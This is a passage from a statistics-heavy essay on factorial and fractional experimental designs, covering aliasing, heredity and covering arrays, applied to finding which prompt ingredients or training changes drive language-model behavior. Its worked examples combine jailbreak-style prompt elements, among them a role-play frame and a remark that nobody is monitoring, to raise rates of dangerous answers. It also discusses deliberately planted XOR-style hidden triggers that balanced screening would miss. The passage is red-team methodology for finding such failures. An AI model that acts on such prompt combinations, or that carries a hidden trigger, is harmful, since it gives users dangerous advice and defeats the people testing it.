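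*Optimal factorial designs for cDNA microarray experiments* (2008) calls the two definitions of a main effect "entirely different" and recommends baseline coding only where every factor has a natural null state. Gender has none, so choosing one level as the baseline would be arbitrary. A prompt ingredient has an obvious null state, its absence, but the language of the prompt doesn't. For a network component, either "intact" or "removed" could be the null state.

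### Behaviors that need many factors at once

Suppose a behavior occurs only when all of *k* factors are present. Factor A then matters only when the other *k* − 1 are all there, which is true in one of every 2^(*k*−1) combinations, so its main effect is 2^−(*k*−1). The interactions have the same size. To see why, code the factors as −1 or +1 and note that (1 + x)/2 equals 1 when a factor is present and 0 when it is absent. The response is the product of these terms:

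y = (1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × … × (1 + x_k)/2

Multiplying out gives every possible product of the x's, each with the coefficient 2^−*k*. An effect is twice its coefficient. With *k* = 8 there are 255 effects, from the main effects up to the eight-factor interaction, and each is 1/128, or about 0.008.

Strong heredity holds exactly in this system, since every interaction has parents as large as itself. Sparsity and hierarchy fail about as badly as they can. Much of this depends on the coding, because in 0/1 coding the whole function is a single term. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) shows that, with two factors, balanced coding needs four coefficients of size ¼, including the constant, while 0/1 coding needs one. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, cite this increase in the number of terms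 as their reason for abandoning balanced coding when they look for local combinations.

XOR has the opposite problem. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) codes both the factors and the response as −1 and +1, which makes the two-factor XOR the product of the two inputs, apart from its sign. An eight-factor version, in which the behavior occurs when an odd number of factors are present, also has a single balanced effect. In 0/1 coding, the eight-factor version needs all 255 terms, and their coefficients double in size with each order, from 1 for the main effects to 128 for the eight-factor interaction.

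Heredity gives little practical help with the eight-factor AND, because the parents are so small. Suppose the behavior always occurs when all *k* factors are present and otherwise occurs 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. The main effect is then δ = 0.9/2^(*k*−1). To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

trials in total, where half the trials include the factor and σ² is the variance of the response.

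| Factors needed | Main effect of each | Trials to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | about 26 |
| 4 | 0.11 | about 320 |
| 6 | 0.028 | about 4,000 |
| 8 | 0.007 | about 59,000 |

Beyond the first few factors, each extra factor roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. These numbers are for one factor tested on its own, so a tester who screens a hundred candidates and corrects for the number of tests would need more trials.

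A tester who suspects the right eight ingredients can do far better. Ten trials, five with all eight and five with none, would usually show that something in the group matters. Removing each ingredient in turn from the full set would then identify all eight, because each removal lowers the rate from 100% to 10%. A tester with no suspicion could include each ingredient in 90% of the prompts instead of half. If there are no unrelated occurrences, this raises each ingredient's average effect from 0.008 to 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The same change would make the effects in an eight-factor OR much harder to detect, because there an ingredient matters only when the other seven are absent.

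### How heredity depends on coding

Hao and Zhang (2015), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, argue that a claim about heredity means nothing until someone specifies the coding. They use a 2004 example from Berwin Turlach, in which the response includes the term (X − 0.5)² and X varies evenly between 0 and 1. Multiplying out gives X² − X + ¼, so the coefficient of X is −1. Measuring X from 0.5 instead of 0 changes the coefficient to 0, and measuring it from 1 changes it to +1. X therefore appears to have a negative, zero or positive effect depending on where it is measured from, even though the system is the same.

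Moving the zero point of B by *c* changes the coefficient of A by *c* times the coefficient of the interaction between A and B. So if there is an interaction, whether a parent effect has a coefficient of zero depends on the choice of zero point.

This could suggest that heredity is only a matter of bookkeeping, but an experimenter also chooses which combinations to run, and that choice determines which average comes out. If B is present in a share *p* of the tests and doesn't depend on A,

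A's average effect = ME(A) + (2*p* − 1)·INT

The balanced main effect is the case *p* = ½, and the two one-at-a-time tests are *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. For XOR, the formula gives 1 − 2*p*. A tester whose prompts contain B only 10% of the time would measure an effect of 0.8 for A and easily detect it, but A would appear to have no effect in a balanced experiment. More generally, whenever an interaction is larger than A's main effect, some value of *p* makes A's average effect zero.

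Variable-selection software often sets the coding without making this obvious to the user. Yuan, Joseph and Zou (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection and Estimation*, shift every variable so that its observed average is zero, then require each interaction to have active parents. They prove that their method selects the right terms as the data grow, provided the true model obeys heredity in that coding. Whether a real system meets this condition depends partly on how often each factor was present in the data.

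Hao and Zhang propose calling a factor important if it has a main effect or takes part in any interaction. This definition doesn't depend on coding, and it makes the parents of every interaction important. But it can't help a tester decide which factors to drop, because the tester would already need to know the interactions. They also state that a main-effects-first method can succeed only if the best equation with main effects alone gives every important factor a nonzero coefficient. In Turlach's example, that equation gives X a coefficient of exactly zero, so even unlimited data would not help.

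The same ambiguity appears in biochemical measurements. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) analyzes all eight combinations of three mutations in a protein and the small molecule it binds. The response is binding energy in kilocalories per mole, with higher values meaning weaker binding. Relative to the natural versions, one mutation in the molecule adds 2.22 and one in the protein adds 2.05. Averaged over all backgrounds, the two effects are −0.41 and 0.23. The interaction between them, with the factor of one half that Yates used, is −1.46. The molecule's mutation weakens binding to the natural protein by 2.22 but strengthens binding to the mutated protein by 1.54, which is close to an XOR pattern.

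Poelwijk and colleagues argue that averaged effects best describe a mutation's general role, because effects measured from one reference may be peculiar to that reference. But they also note that most combinations of many mutations don't produce a working protein, so averaging over all combinations is a poor way to learn about proteins that work. Removing half of a network's components at random raises the same problem, because most of the resulting networks will hardly function. A balanced experiment on components therefore makes sense only for a small set that can all be removed together with the network still able to perform its task.

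Scaling conventions can mislead too. In a second data set, on four mutations in a potassium channel, Poelwijk and colleagues report a four-way interaction of 19.07 against an average main effect of 1.63, and conclude that the four-way term dominates. But they don't divide interactions by the factors of two that give all effects equal precision. On Yates's scale the four-way interaction is 19.07/8, or about 2.4, which is still remarkably large for a four-way interaction but smaller than the largest main effect, 3.5.

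### Exact and near cancellation

Hao and Zhang also defend strong heredity geometrically. They treat the two main effects and the interaction as a point in three-dimensional space. Strong heredity excludes only the points where the interaction is nonzero and at least one main effect is exactly zero. Those points lie on two planes, which have no volume. If the three numbers come from a continuous distribution, the point has zero probability of lying on either plane, so strong heredity would almost certainly hold.

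This argument is mathematically correct but of little practical help, because no experiment can distinguish a main effect of exactly zero from a very small one. By its standard, the grooving in Li's clutch experiment counts as a valid parent, even though screening by main effects would have dropped it. An analyst has to worry about every point within the noise of either plane, and those points fill two slabs that have volume.

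To calculate the size of the slabs, suppose that the main effects of A and B are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and that an experiment detects effects with magnitude greater than λ. If it detects the interaction between A and B, it will miss at least one of their main effects with probability 1 − (1 − λ)², and both with probability λ².

| Smallest detectable effect (λ) | At least one parent missed | Both parents missed |
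|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 16% |

Halving λ takes four times as much data. In this calculation, weak heredity is much less likely to fail than strong heredity, because it fails only when two separate near-cancellations occur together.

Statisticians who infer causes from observational data have had the same debate about faithfulness, the assumption that effects along different causal paths never cancel exactly. If it holds, causally connected variables are always statistically dependent. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) describes the zero-volume argument as perhaps the "most powerful and frequently used defense" of the assumption, then studies a stricter version that requires every real dependence to exceed a minimum size. This version rules out a set of models with nonzero volume.

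*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, by Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), is about how much of the parameter space these problematic values fill. Uhler et al. prove that in the simplest networks, trees with *p* variables, they fill at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(*p*−1) of it. With ten variables and a threshold λ of 0.1, that is at least 61%. The share is larger for networks with loops. The coefficients of an ordinary linear model behave in the same way, so the result also applies to main effects. The more parents an analyst needs to find, the more likely it is that at least one has an effect too small to detect.

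Researchers still use the zero-volume argument. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) uses it to justify assuming that exact cancellations don't occur. Erginbas and colleagues assume that no group of nonzero coefficients sums to zero, which is almost certain if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Their search discards any group of terms whose sum is zero, much as a tester discards a factor with no main effect. XOR violates the assumption because its 0/1 coefficients are 1, 1 and −2.

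That example points to a deeper weakness in the zero-volume argument, which assumes that effects come from a continuous distribution. This assumption suits yields and temperatures better than logic. If a response is always 0 or 1, only a finite number of tables are possible, and XOR patterns make up two of the ten with an interaction, a share well above zero. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in a network can also choose XOR deliberately.

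A main-effects-first search can miss parents even when heredity holds. Hao and Zhang ran 100 simulations with 1,000 candidate variables and 200 observations. A method that chose main effects first and then looked for interactions among them found all the important main effects in 62% of the simulations. Their alternative, which considers an interaction as soon as both its parents are in the model, found them all in every simulation. It can only find interactions whose parents it has already selected, so missing parents in the underlying system can't explain the difference. Their explanation is that a method that ignores interactions at first treats them as noise, which makes weak main effects harder to detect.

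### Probabilities, log-odds and thresholds

Taking logarithms added interactions to Li's clutch data, but a change of scale can also remove one. Suppose a network gives dangerous advice in 1% of answers with neither of two ingredients, 10% with only one, and 55% with both. On the probability scale, each main effect is 0.27 and the interaction is 0.18. The odds of dangerous advice (the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't) are 1/99 with neither ingredient, 1/9 with only one, and 11/9 with both. Each ingredient multiplies the odds by 11 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero on a log-odds scale.

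Log-odds are a common choice of scale for language models. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, score each prompt by the log-odds of a particular next word before they look for interactions among the prompt's parts. In biology, *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure* takes logarithms of bacterial resistance because the effects of mutations on it multiply. Poelwijk and colleagues insist that an analyst should justify the scale before computing any interactions, since the scale defines what it means for two factors to act independently. Justifying a scale is easier for them than for most analysts, because in physics independent contributions to binding energy add, but there is no comparable theory for the rate at which a chatbot gives bad advice.

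Changing the scale can also change whether heredity holds. Suppose that A raises the rate of a behavior from 1% to 11% when B is absent and lowers it from 60% to 50% when B is present. On the probability scale, the two changes cancel, so A has no main effect and strong heredity fails. On the log-odds scale, the first change is 2.50 and the second is −0.41. They average to a main effect of 1.05 for A, so strong heredity holds.

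Thresholds are a cruder change of scale. Suppose each factor adds one point to some internal score, with no interaction, and the behavior occurs when the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the tester observes AND, and if it is 1, the tester observes OR. A threshold can also hide an interaction. If the behavior's rate is 2% when neither or both factors are present and 30% when exactly one is, a tester who records only whether the rate exceeds 50% will see no effect.

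Some interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of the responses. For example, if A raises the response without B and lowers it with B, it does so on all such scales. In a strict XOR, both main effects are exactly zero, so the response with neither factor must equal the response with both, and the response with A alone must equal the response with B alone. Because the table contains only two different numbers, both main effects stay at zero on any scale. A clean XOR therefore can't result from the choice between probabilities and log-odds.

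The exception is a measure that picks out the middle of a range. Suppose graders sort answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and each of two prompt ingredients moves the answer up one level. The ingredients don't interact on that scale. But partial compliance occurs when exactly one of them is present, so a tester who records only the rate of partial compliance will see a perfect XOR.

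## How reduced designs hide interactions

A balanced experiment that includes every combination can detect an XOR interaction, because it measures the interaction as well as the two main effects, which are zero. But the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so experimenters often run a *fractional factorial*, which tests only a chosen subset. In that subset, an interaction can look like the effect of another factor or not show up in the data.

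A reduced design can hide an interaction even with only three factors. Suppose a tester has three prompt ingredients, A, B and C, and can run only four of the eight combinations. A standard choice is to run all four combinations of A and B, and to include C whenever A and B are both present or both absent. In −1 and +1 coding, this rule is C = AB. Suppose the behavior occurs when exactly one of A and B is present, and C has no effect.

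| A | B | C = AB | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | + | 0 |
| + | − | − | 1 |
| − | + | − | 1 |
| + | + | + | 0 |

The behavior occurs in half of the runs with A and half of the runs without it, so A appears to have no effect. The same is true of B. The behavior never occurs with C and always occurs without C, so C appears to have a main effect of −1. A tester who screens by main effects would drop A and B, the two ingredients that produce the behavior, and might add C to every prompt as a safeguard.

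### Aliases and resolution

The column of signs for C is identical to the column for the product AB, so when the tester subtracts the average without C from the average with C, the result is ME(C) + INT(A, B). No analysis of these four runs can separate the two effects. Statisticians call C and AB *aliases*.

A little algebra gives all the aliases in a design. Any column of signs multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, written I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives I = ABC, the design's *defining relation*. Multiplying the defining relation by any effect then gives that effect's alias:

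A = BC, B = AC, C = AB

The three-factor interaction ABC is +1 in every run, so it merges with the overall mean.

Smaller fractions have longer chains of aliases. The tester with five ingredients could run only eight of the 32 combinations by using all combinations of A, B and C, letting the product AB set the signs of D and letting AC set those of E. The defining relation then contains ABD, ACE and the product of those two words, BCDE:

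I = ABD = ACE = BCDE

Multiplying by A gives A = BD = CE = ABCDE, so the apparent main effect of A is the sum of four effects. Eight runs yield only eight numbers, which is too few to estimate the full factorial's 31 effects and mean separately.

The *resolution* of a design is the number of letters in the shortest word of its defining relation. An analyst can use it to work out which kinds of effect estimates might include an interaction between A and B.

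| Resolution | Main effects can be aliases of | Two-factor interactions can be aliases of | How an XOR between A and B can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-factor interactions | main effects | as a main effect of another factor |
| IV | three-factor interactions | other two-factor interactions | as an interaction between two other factors |
| V | four-factor interactions | three-factor interactions | as itself, if three-factor interactions are negligible |

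The eight-run design for five ingredients has resolution III. Setting E = ABCD instead gives a sixteen-run design with resolution V, which needs half of the full design's 32 runs.

### Four prompt ingredients in eight runs

Resolution IV may look like enough protection, since no two-factor interaction can pass for a main effect. Suppose the tester studies an expert claim (A), a deadline (B), a role-play frame (C) and a remark that nobody is monitoring the conversation (D). The true rate of dangerous answers is

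rate = 0.3 − 0.2·AB + 0.05·C + 0.05·D

The role-play frame and the remark each raise the rate by 0.1. The rate is also 0.4 higher when exactly one of the expert claim and the deadline is present (an XOR). The tester, who doesn't know about these effects, runs the eight of the sixteen combinations that satisfy D = ABC, so the defining relation is I = ABCD.

| A | B | C | D = ABC | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
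| − | − | − | − | 0.0 |
| + | − | − | + | 0.5 |
| − | + | − | + | 0.5 |
| + | + | − | − | 0.0 |
| − | − | + | + | 0.2 |
| + | − | + | − | 0.5 |
| − | + | + | − | 0.5 |
| + | + | + | + | 0.2 |

Even if the tester measures these rates without noise, the eight runs give only seven differences between averages, and each difference is the sum of two effects.

| Effects in the sum | Estimate |
|---|---|
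| A + BCD | 0 |
| B + ACD | 0 |
| C + ABD | 0.10 |
| D + ABC | 0.10 |
| AB + CD | −0.40 |
| AC + BD | 0 |
| AD + BC | 0 |

The main effects of C and D are active and those of A and B are not. The largest estimate by far belongs to either AB or CD. AB has no active parent and CD has two, so an analyst who trusts heredity, in either form, will choose CD and fit

rate = 0.3 − 0.2·CD + 0.05·C + 0.05·D

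This equation reproduces all eight measured rates exactly, but it is off by 0.4 in all eight untested combinations, because AB and CD have opposite signs in every one of them. For example, for an untested prompt with the expert claim, the role-play frame and the remark but no deadline (A+, B−, C+, D+), the equation predicts a rate of 0.2, but the true rate is 0.6. Half of the predictions are too high and half are too low, so their average is correct. A spot check that pooled random new prompts into a single rate would therefore not expose the mistake.

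The data also seem to confirm the wrong model. Once the analyst drops A and B, the eight runs become two copies of the four combinations of C and D, and both copies give the same results (0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2). The runs in each matching pair agree because the design reverses A and B together, and reversing both inputs of an XOR leaves the output unchanged, so their agreement isn't evidence that A and B don't matter.

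How bad was the bet on CD? An equation with only AB and an equation with only CD fit these runs equally well, so the data cancel out of the comparison and the odds between them are whatever the analyst believed beforehand. In Li's collection of published experiments, 33% of pairs with two active parents interacted, against 0.48% of pairs with none. If an interaction of either kind is equally likely to have the observed size, the odds in favor of CD are

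(0.33 × 0.9952) / (0.0048 × 0.67) ≈ 100 to 1

If the second rate is 2.6%, the upper end of its confidence interval, the odds drop to about 18 to 1. For an experiment like those in Li's collection, CD would be a sensible guess. But the confidence in that guess comes entirely from other people's experiments on things like clutches and paper, not from the tester's eight prompts.

Relaxing the heredity rule doesn't solve this problem. Chipman's relaxed prior gives an interaction a probability of 0.01 when it has no active parents and 0.5 when it has two. In Chipman's simulation, strong data could raise the probability of an interaction with no active parents a hundredfold, because AB was not an alias of any other candidate term. With I = ABCD, AB and CD are aliases, so the experiment can't change the prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of CD over AB.

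### Cancellation and repetition

At least the tester in this example could see that some interaction was present. If two aliases have opposite signs, they can hide each other. Suppose the true rate is

rate = 0.3 − 0.1·AB + 0.1·CD + 0.05·C + 0.05·D

In the eight tested runs, AB always equals CD, so the two interactions cancel. The tester sees rates between 0.2 and 0.4, which a model with no interactions fits perfectly. For the untested combination from before (A+, B−, C+, D+), that model predicts 0.4, but the true rate is again 0.6. Heredity doesn't help here, because the tester has no unexplained effect to assign.

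Simple logic can produce exact cancellation of this kind. Suppose a behavior occurs only when all four ingredients are present. All fifteen effects then equal 1/8, as shown in the earlier expansion of the AND function. If the tester runs the other half of the combinations, where I = −ABCD, the seven estimates are differences such as A − BCD and AB − CD, and they all equal zero. This is because that half doesn't include the prompt with all four ingredients, so the behavior never occurs in the test.

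Collecting more answers to the same prompts is easy with a language model and reduces the noise, but it can't help with either problem. The estimate of −0.40 for AB + CD has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 answers to each of the eight prompts, and about 0.003 with 10,000. The tester then knows the sum precisely but still can't tell how much of it comes from AB and how much from CD. The p-value for the CD term in the fitted equation will be extremely small, which makes the wrong model look better established.

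### Plackett–Burman designs

In the designs described so far, two effects are either completely separate or completely mixed. In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a different kind of design, in which the number of runs is a multiple of four but need not be a power of two. With the twelve-run version, experimenters can estimate the main effects of up to eleven factors independently of one another. They use it to screen factors in few runs.

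Its aliases are partial. Xu, Phoa and Wong (2009), in *Recent developments in nonregular fractional factorial designs*, explain that in the twelve-run design the interaction AB is uncorrelated with A and B but has a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3 with every other main effect. The estimate for a factor C is therefore

estimate for C = ME(C) ± ⅓·INT(A, B) ± ⅓·INT(A, D) ± …

with one term for every pair of factors that excludes C. With seven factors, fifteen interactions leak into each main effect.

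When heredity fails, this can make screening by main effects discard the ingredients that matter. Suppose a tester puts eleven ingredients into the twelve runs, and the only real effect is an XOR of −0.4 between A and B. A and B are then the only ingredients with estimates of zero. Each of the other nine is inert but has an estimate of +0.13 or −0.13, and together these nine account for all of the variation in the data. With only seven ingredients, the five inert ones still account for 5/9 of it, or 56%.

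Partial aliasing also has an advantage. Two interactions with no factor in common, such as AB and CD, have a correlation of only ±1/3 in this design, so an analyst can tell them apart. Xu and colleagues report that for any four factors, the twelve runs are enough to estimate all four main effects and all six two-factor interactions if higher-order interactions are negligible. The tester with the expert claim and the deadline could have avoided the mistake by running the twelve prompts in this design instead of eight.

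Statisticians have extended the definition of resolution to reflect this. The twelve-run design has a *generalized resolution* of 3.67. The 3 means that main effects mix with two-factor interactions, as in any resolution III design, and the 0.67 is one minus the correlation of 1/3. A design with complete mixing would have a generalized resolution of 3.0.

The advantage shrinks when the experimenter doesn't know which four factors matter. Seven factors have a total of 28 main effects and two-factor interactions, which can form 20,475 four-term models. The analyst has to choose among these models using twelve numbers, so many of them will fit well by chance.

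### Hamada and Wu's procedure

The procedure in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing* uses heredity to cut down this list. As Xu and colleagues set it out, the analyst

1. tests all the main effects, along with any interactions uncorrelated with them, and keeps the significant ones;
2. considers the effects kept so far together with every two-factor interaction that has at least one significant parent, adding terms one at a time as long as they improve the fit;
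3. considers the effects kept so far together with all the main effects again, in case an interaction had hidden one of them;
4. repeats the second and third steps until the model stops changing.

A conventional analysis would stop after the first step.

The study of repaired titanium castings used the twelve-run design, and it shows what the extra steps can achieve. Only F has a clearly significant main effect, so the second step considers the six interactions that involve F instead of all 21. The best is FG, and the model becomes

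log life = 5.73 + 0.458·F − 0.459·FG

Averaging the published responses for each combination of F and G, with three castings runs in each, makes the pattern plain.

| | G − | G + |
|---|---|---|
| F − | 4.72 | 5.82 |
| F + | 6.56 | 5.82 |

F raises log life by 1.83, but only at one setting of G. G raises log life by 1.10 when F is low and lowers it by 0.73 when F is high, so its main effect is only 0.18. An experimenter who screened by main effects would have discarded G and never learned that F's effect depends on G.

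FG only partly explains why D, the heat treatment, has the wrong sign. The estimate for D includes one third of FG, so a negative FG lowers it. But D's coefficient is −0.258 without FG in the model and about −0.12 with F and FG included, which is still the wrong sign. The remainder is small enough to be noise, since even the original estimate had a p-value of about 0.2.

Heredity helped in this case because F, a parent of the interaction, had a large main effect. The procedure fails if the only real effect is an XOR between A and B. The first step may select a few inert factors whose estimated main effects include a third of the AB interaction, and the second step is then limited to interactions that involve those factors. AB can enter the search only if A or B is selected by chance. Xu and colleagues report Hamada and Wu's view that the strategy works well when sparsity and heredity both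 hold and the correlations between partial aliases are small to moderate.

A two-stage method that Cheng and Wu proposed in 2001, and that Xu and colleagues describe, relies on heredity even more heavily. It screens factors first, then fits interactions and curvature only among the factors that passed. When Xu, Cheng and Wu applied it to an eighteen-run experiment on radio-frequency chokes, four of eight factors passed, and the final model explained 96% of the variation. If screening is based only on main effects, the same method would probably miss FG in the castings data, because G would not pass. At the other extreme, an analyst can search all subsets of terms, which Wu and Hamada later recommended where possible. That search can find a parentless interaction, but it also has many more chances to find a false one. *A New Analysis Strategy for Designs With Complex Aliasing* (2020) analyzes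 the same kind of data with the adaptive lasso, a newer regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero.

### The cost of separating aliases

The reliable way to separate aliases is to run combinations that the first experiment left out. In the four-ingredient example, running the other half of the full factorial separates them all. The tester can generate that half by reversing the signs of one factor in all eight runs, a technique called *foldover*, which changes the defining relation to I = −ABCD. The original half gave AB + CD = −0.40 and the new half gives AB − CD = −0.40, so AB = −0.40 and CD = 0.

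Reversing all four factors would waste the money, because ABCD is the product of their four signs and stays the same when all of them are reversed. The tester would get the same eight prompts in a different order. Stat-Ease's *Foldover*, a help page for experimental-design software, warns that reversing all the factors in any resolution IV design separates no additional effects.

Half as many extra runs are enough if the tester cares only about two-factor interactions. NIST, the US standards agency, works through this same eight-run design in its engineering handbook. The experimenter takes the four runs in which one factor is at − and repeats them with that factor at +. Applied to A, this adds four prompts:

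| A | B | C | D | CD model predicts | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | − | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| + | + | − | + | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| + | − | + | + | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With twelve runs in total, no two-factor interaction shares its column of signs with another. The extra runs add little precision, however, because the estimates are still correlated. NIST calculates a standard error of σ/√8 for each coefficient, whereas a fully balanced twelve-run design would give σ/√12. NIST's model also includes a term for any overall shift between the first and second batches of runs, a sensible precaution when a company may update a chatbot between them.

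A tester who is sure that the interaction is either AB or CD needs just one extra prompt. For A+, B−, C+, D+, the two models predict dangerous answers at rates of 0.6 and 0.2. If the tester collects ten answers, the probability that five or more are dangerous is 83% under the first model and 3% under the second. These ten answers distinguish the two models far better than another 10,000 answers to each of the original eight prompts would.

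Designs of resolution III need a different foldover, one that reverses every factor. This changes the sign of words with an odd number of letters, so the combined runs separate main effects from two-factor interactions. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful Foldover Designs*, note that many popular designs for studying curved responses rely on this guarantee. However, the foldover doesn't separate the interactions from one another. In the eight-run design for five ingredients, it removes ABD and ACE from the defining relation but leaves BCDE, so BC and DE are still aliases after sixteen runs. If the tester had planned sixteen runs from the start with E = ABCD, all the two-factor interactions would have been separate from one another.

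That kind of resolution becomes expensive as factors are added. For eight factors the choices look like this:

| Design for eight factors | Runs | Two-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | partly mixed with main effects |
| Resolution IV | 16 | 28 interactions in seven groups of four |
| Three-quarter design | 48 | all 28 estimable |
| Resolution V | 64 | all 28 estimable |
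| Full factorial | 256 | all estimable, with all higher orders |

NIST's 48-run design leaves out a quarter of the 64 runs and can still estimate the mean, the eight main effects and the 28 two-factor interactions. Testing 48 or 64 combinations is easy for prompts but may not be feasible for training choices.

A resolution V design has the same problem at a higher order. In the sixteen-run design with I = ABCDE, the interaction AB is an alias of CDE. If the behavior depends on whether an odd number of C, D and E are present, the tester will see what looks like an interaction between A and B, with no active main effects. The experimenter has to decide which orders of interaction are worth extra runs to separate, and that decision relies on hierarchy just as choosing CD relied on heredity.

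### Covering arrays and software failures

Software testers often just want to know whether any combination of settings makes a program fail, and can look for the cause later. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an example with three on-off switches in four tests, which are the other half of the three-factor design that opened this section. The tests include all four settings of every pair of switches, so any failure that depends on only two switches will occur in at least one test, although the results can mislead a tester about the cause.

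A *covering array* of strength *t* is a set of tests in which every combination of settings of any *t* factors occurs at least once. The balanced fractions used so far require each combination to occur equally often, and dropping this requirement greatly reduces the number of tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei show an array that covers every three-way combination of ten two-level factors with 13 of the 1,024 possible tests. For *n* factors with *v* settings each, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t·log n, so it rises slowly as factors are added but exponentially as *t* increases.

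These 13 tests can't estimate effects. Ten factors have 10 main effects and 45 two-factor interactions, so an analyst would need at least 56 runs to estimate them all along with the mean. But the tests' coverage doesn't depend on heredity, because an array of strength two includes all four settings of every pair of factors, whether or not either factor has a main effect. This makes an XOR as easy to find as an AND.

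The guarantee assumes that a failure happens every time its conditions are met. But a language model may give a dangerous answer only 30% of the time under the triggering conditions. If only one test contains the trigger, a tester who sends each prompt once would then miss the failure 70% of the time. Collecting nine answers per prompt, or 117 in total, would raise the chance of seeing the failure at least once to 96%. If the model failed only 5% of the time, the tester would need 59 answers per prompt for a 95% chance of seeing it.

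Choosing *t* requires an estimate of how many conditions a failure is likely to involve, and software engineers have studied failure records to get one. The figures below, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compiled from several studies, are the cumulative percentages of failures that need at most the stated number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
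| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these records needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, though it acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing only pairs would have missed from 3% of the failures in medical devices to 47% of the planted errors in the collision avoidance system. The planted errors needed more conditions than most of the naturally occurring ones. This matters when searching for a deliberately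 hidden trigger, although the evidence is weak because it comes from only one program.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices contained enough information to count the conditions behind each failure. Failures that need many conditions are presumably harder to reproduce and describe, so they may be more common among the other 233. Kuhn et al. also caution that the approach may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events, and a long conversation with a chatbot is such a sequence.

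Software failures tend to have simple triggers, plausibly because programmers write simple conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, the points where a program decides what to do next. About 74% of them depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. Nobody writes the conditions inside a trained network, so this explanation may not apply to neural networks, and software records can't show how many inputs a network's conditions combine.

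The records also don't show how often heredity holds, because they give the number of conditions in each failure but not how those conditions combine. A two-condition failure could be an AND, which obeys heredity, or an XOR, which violates it.

Once a covering array finds a failure, the tester can look for the cause by changing the failing case one ingredient at a time. The eight prompts with I = ABCD also form a covering array of strength three, and four of them had a rate of 0.5. Suppose the tester starts with one of these four, the prompt with the expert claim and the role-play frame (A+, B−, C+, D−). Removing the expert claim lowers the rate to 0.1, and so does adding the deadline. Removing the role-play frame lowers it only to 0.4, and adding the remark about monitoring raises it to 0.6. Under the CD model, changing the expert claim or the deadline should make no difference, so these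 four extra prompts are enough to reject it.

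## Factorial experiments on language models

Before tracing a failure to its cause, a tester has to decide which factors to study. The evidence for choosing them by their main effects comes from engineering, chemistry and biology. Gathering similar evidence for language models requires experiments that cross several factors and publish estimates of the interactions. Two studies from 2026 do this, one on training choices and one on prompts.

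### Five training changes

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with and without five published improvements. The response variable is the validation loss, which measures, in nats per token, how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

| Factor | Change | Main effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| E | Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks | −0.0983 |
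| M | Muon, a newer training algorithm, for most of the weights | −0.0506 |
| H | Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent memory, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.0365 |
| S | Extra normalization steps | −0.0194 |
| G | A gate on the output of each attention layer, with narrower layers elsewhere to keep the size similar | +0.0018 |

Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each, choosing those that satisfy I = GMSEH, a resolution V design. The second run used a different random seed, which changed the initial weights and the stretch of training text.

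The repeated runs give a direct estimate of the noise, a standard deviation of 0.0036 per run. From this, Sengupta calculates a margin of ±0.0043 for the average of the two seeds, corrected for fifteen comparisons. Four main effects and six of the ten pairwise estimates fall outside this margin.

| Pair | Alias | Estimate | Active parents | Outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | both | yes |
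| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | one | yes |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | both | yes |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | both | yes |
| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | one | yes |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | one | yes |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | both | no |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | one | no |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | both | no |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | both | no |

If we take the pairs at face value for now, strong heredity fails for half of the active interactions, the three that involve the gate. Weak heredity could not fail, because only one factor was inactive.

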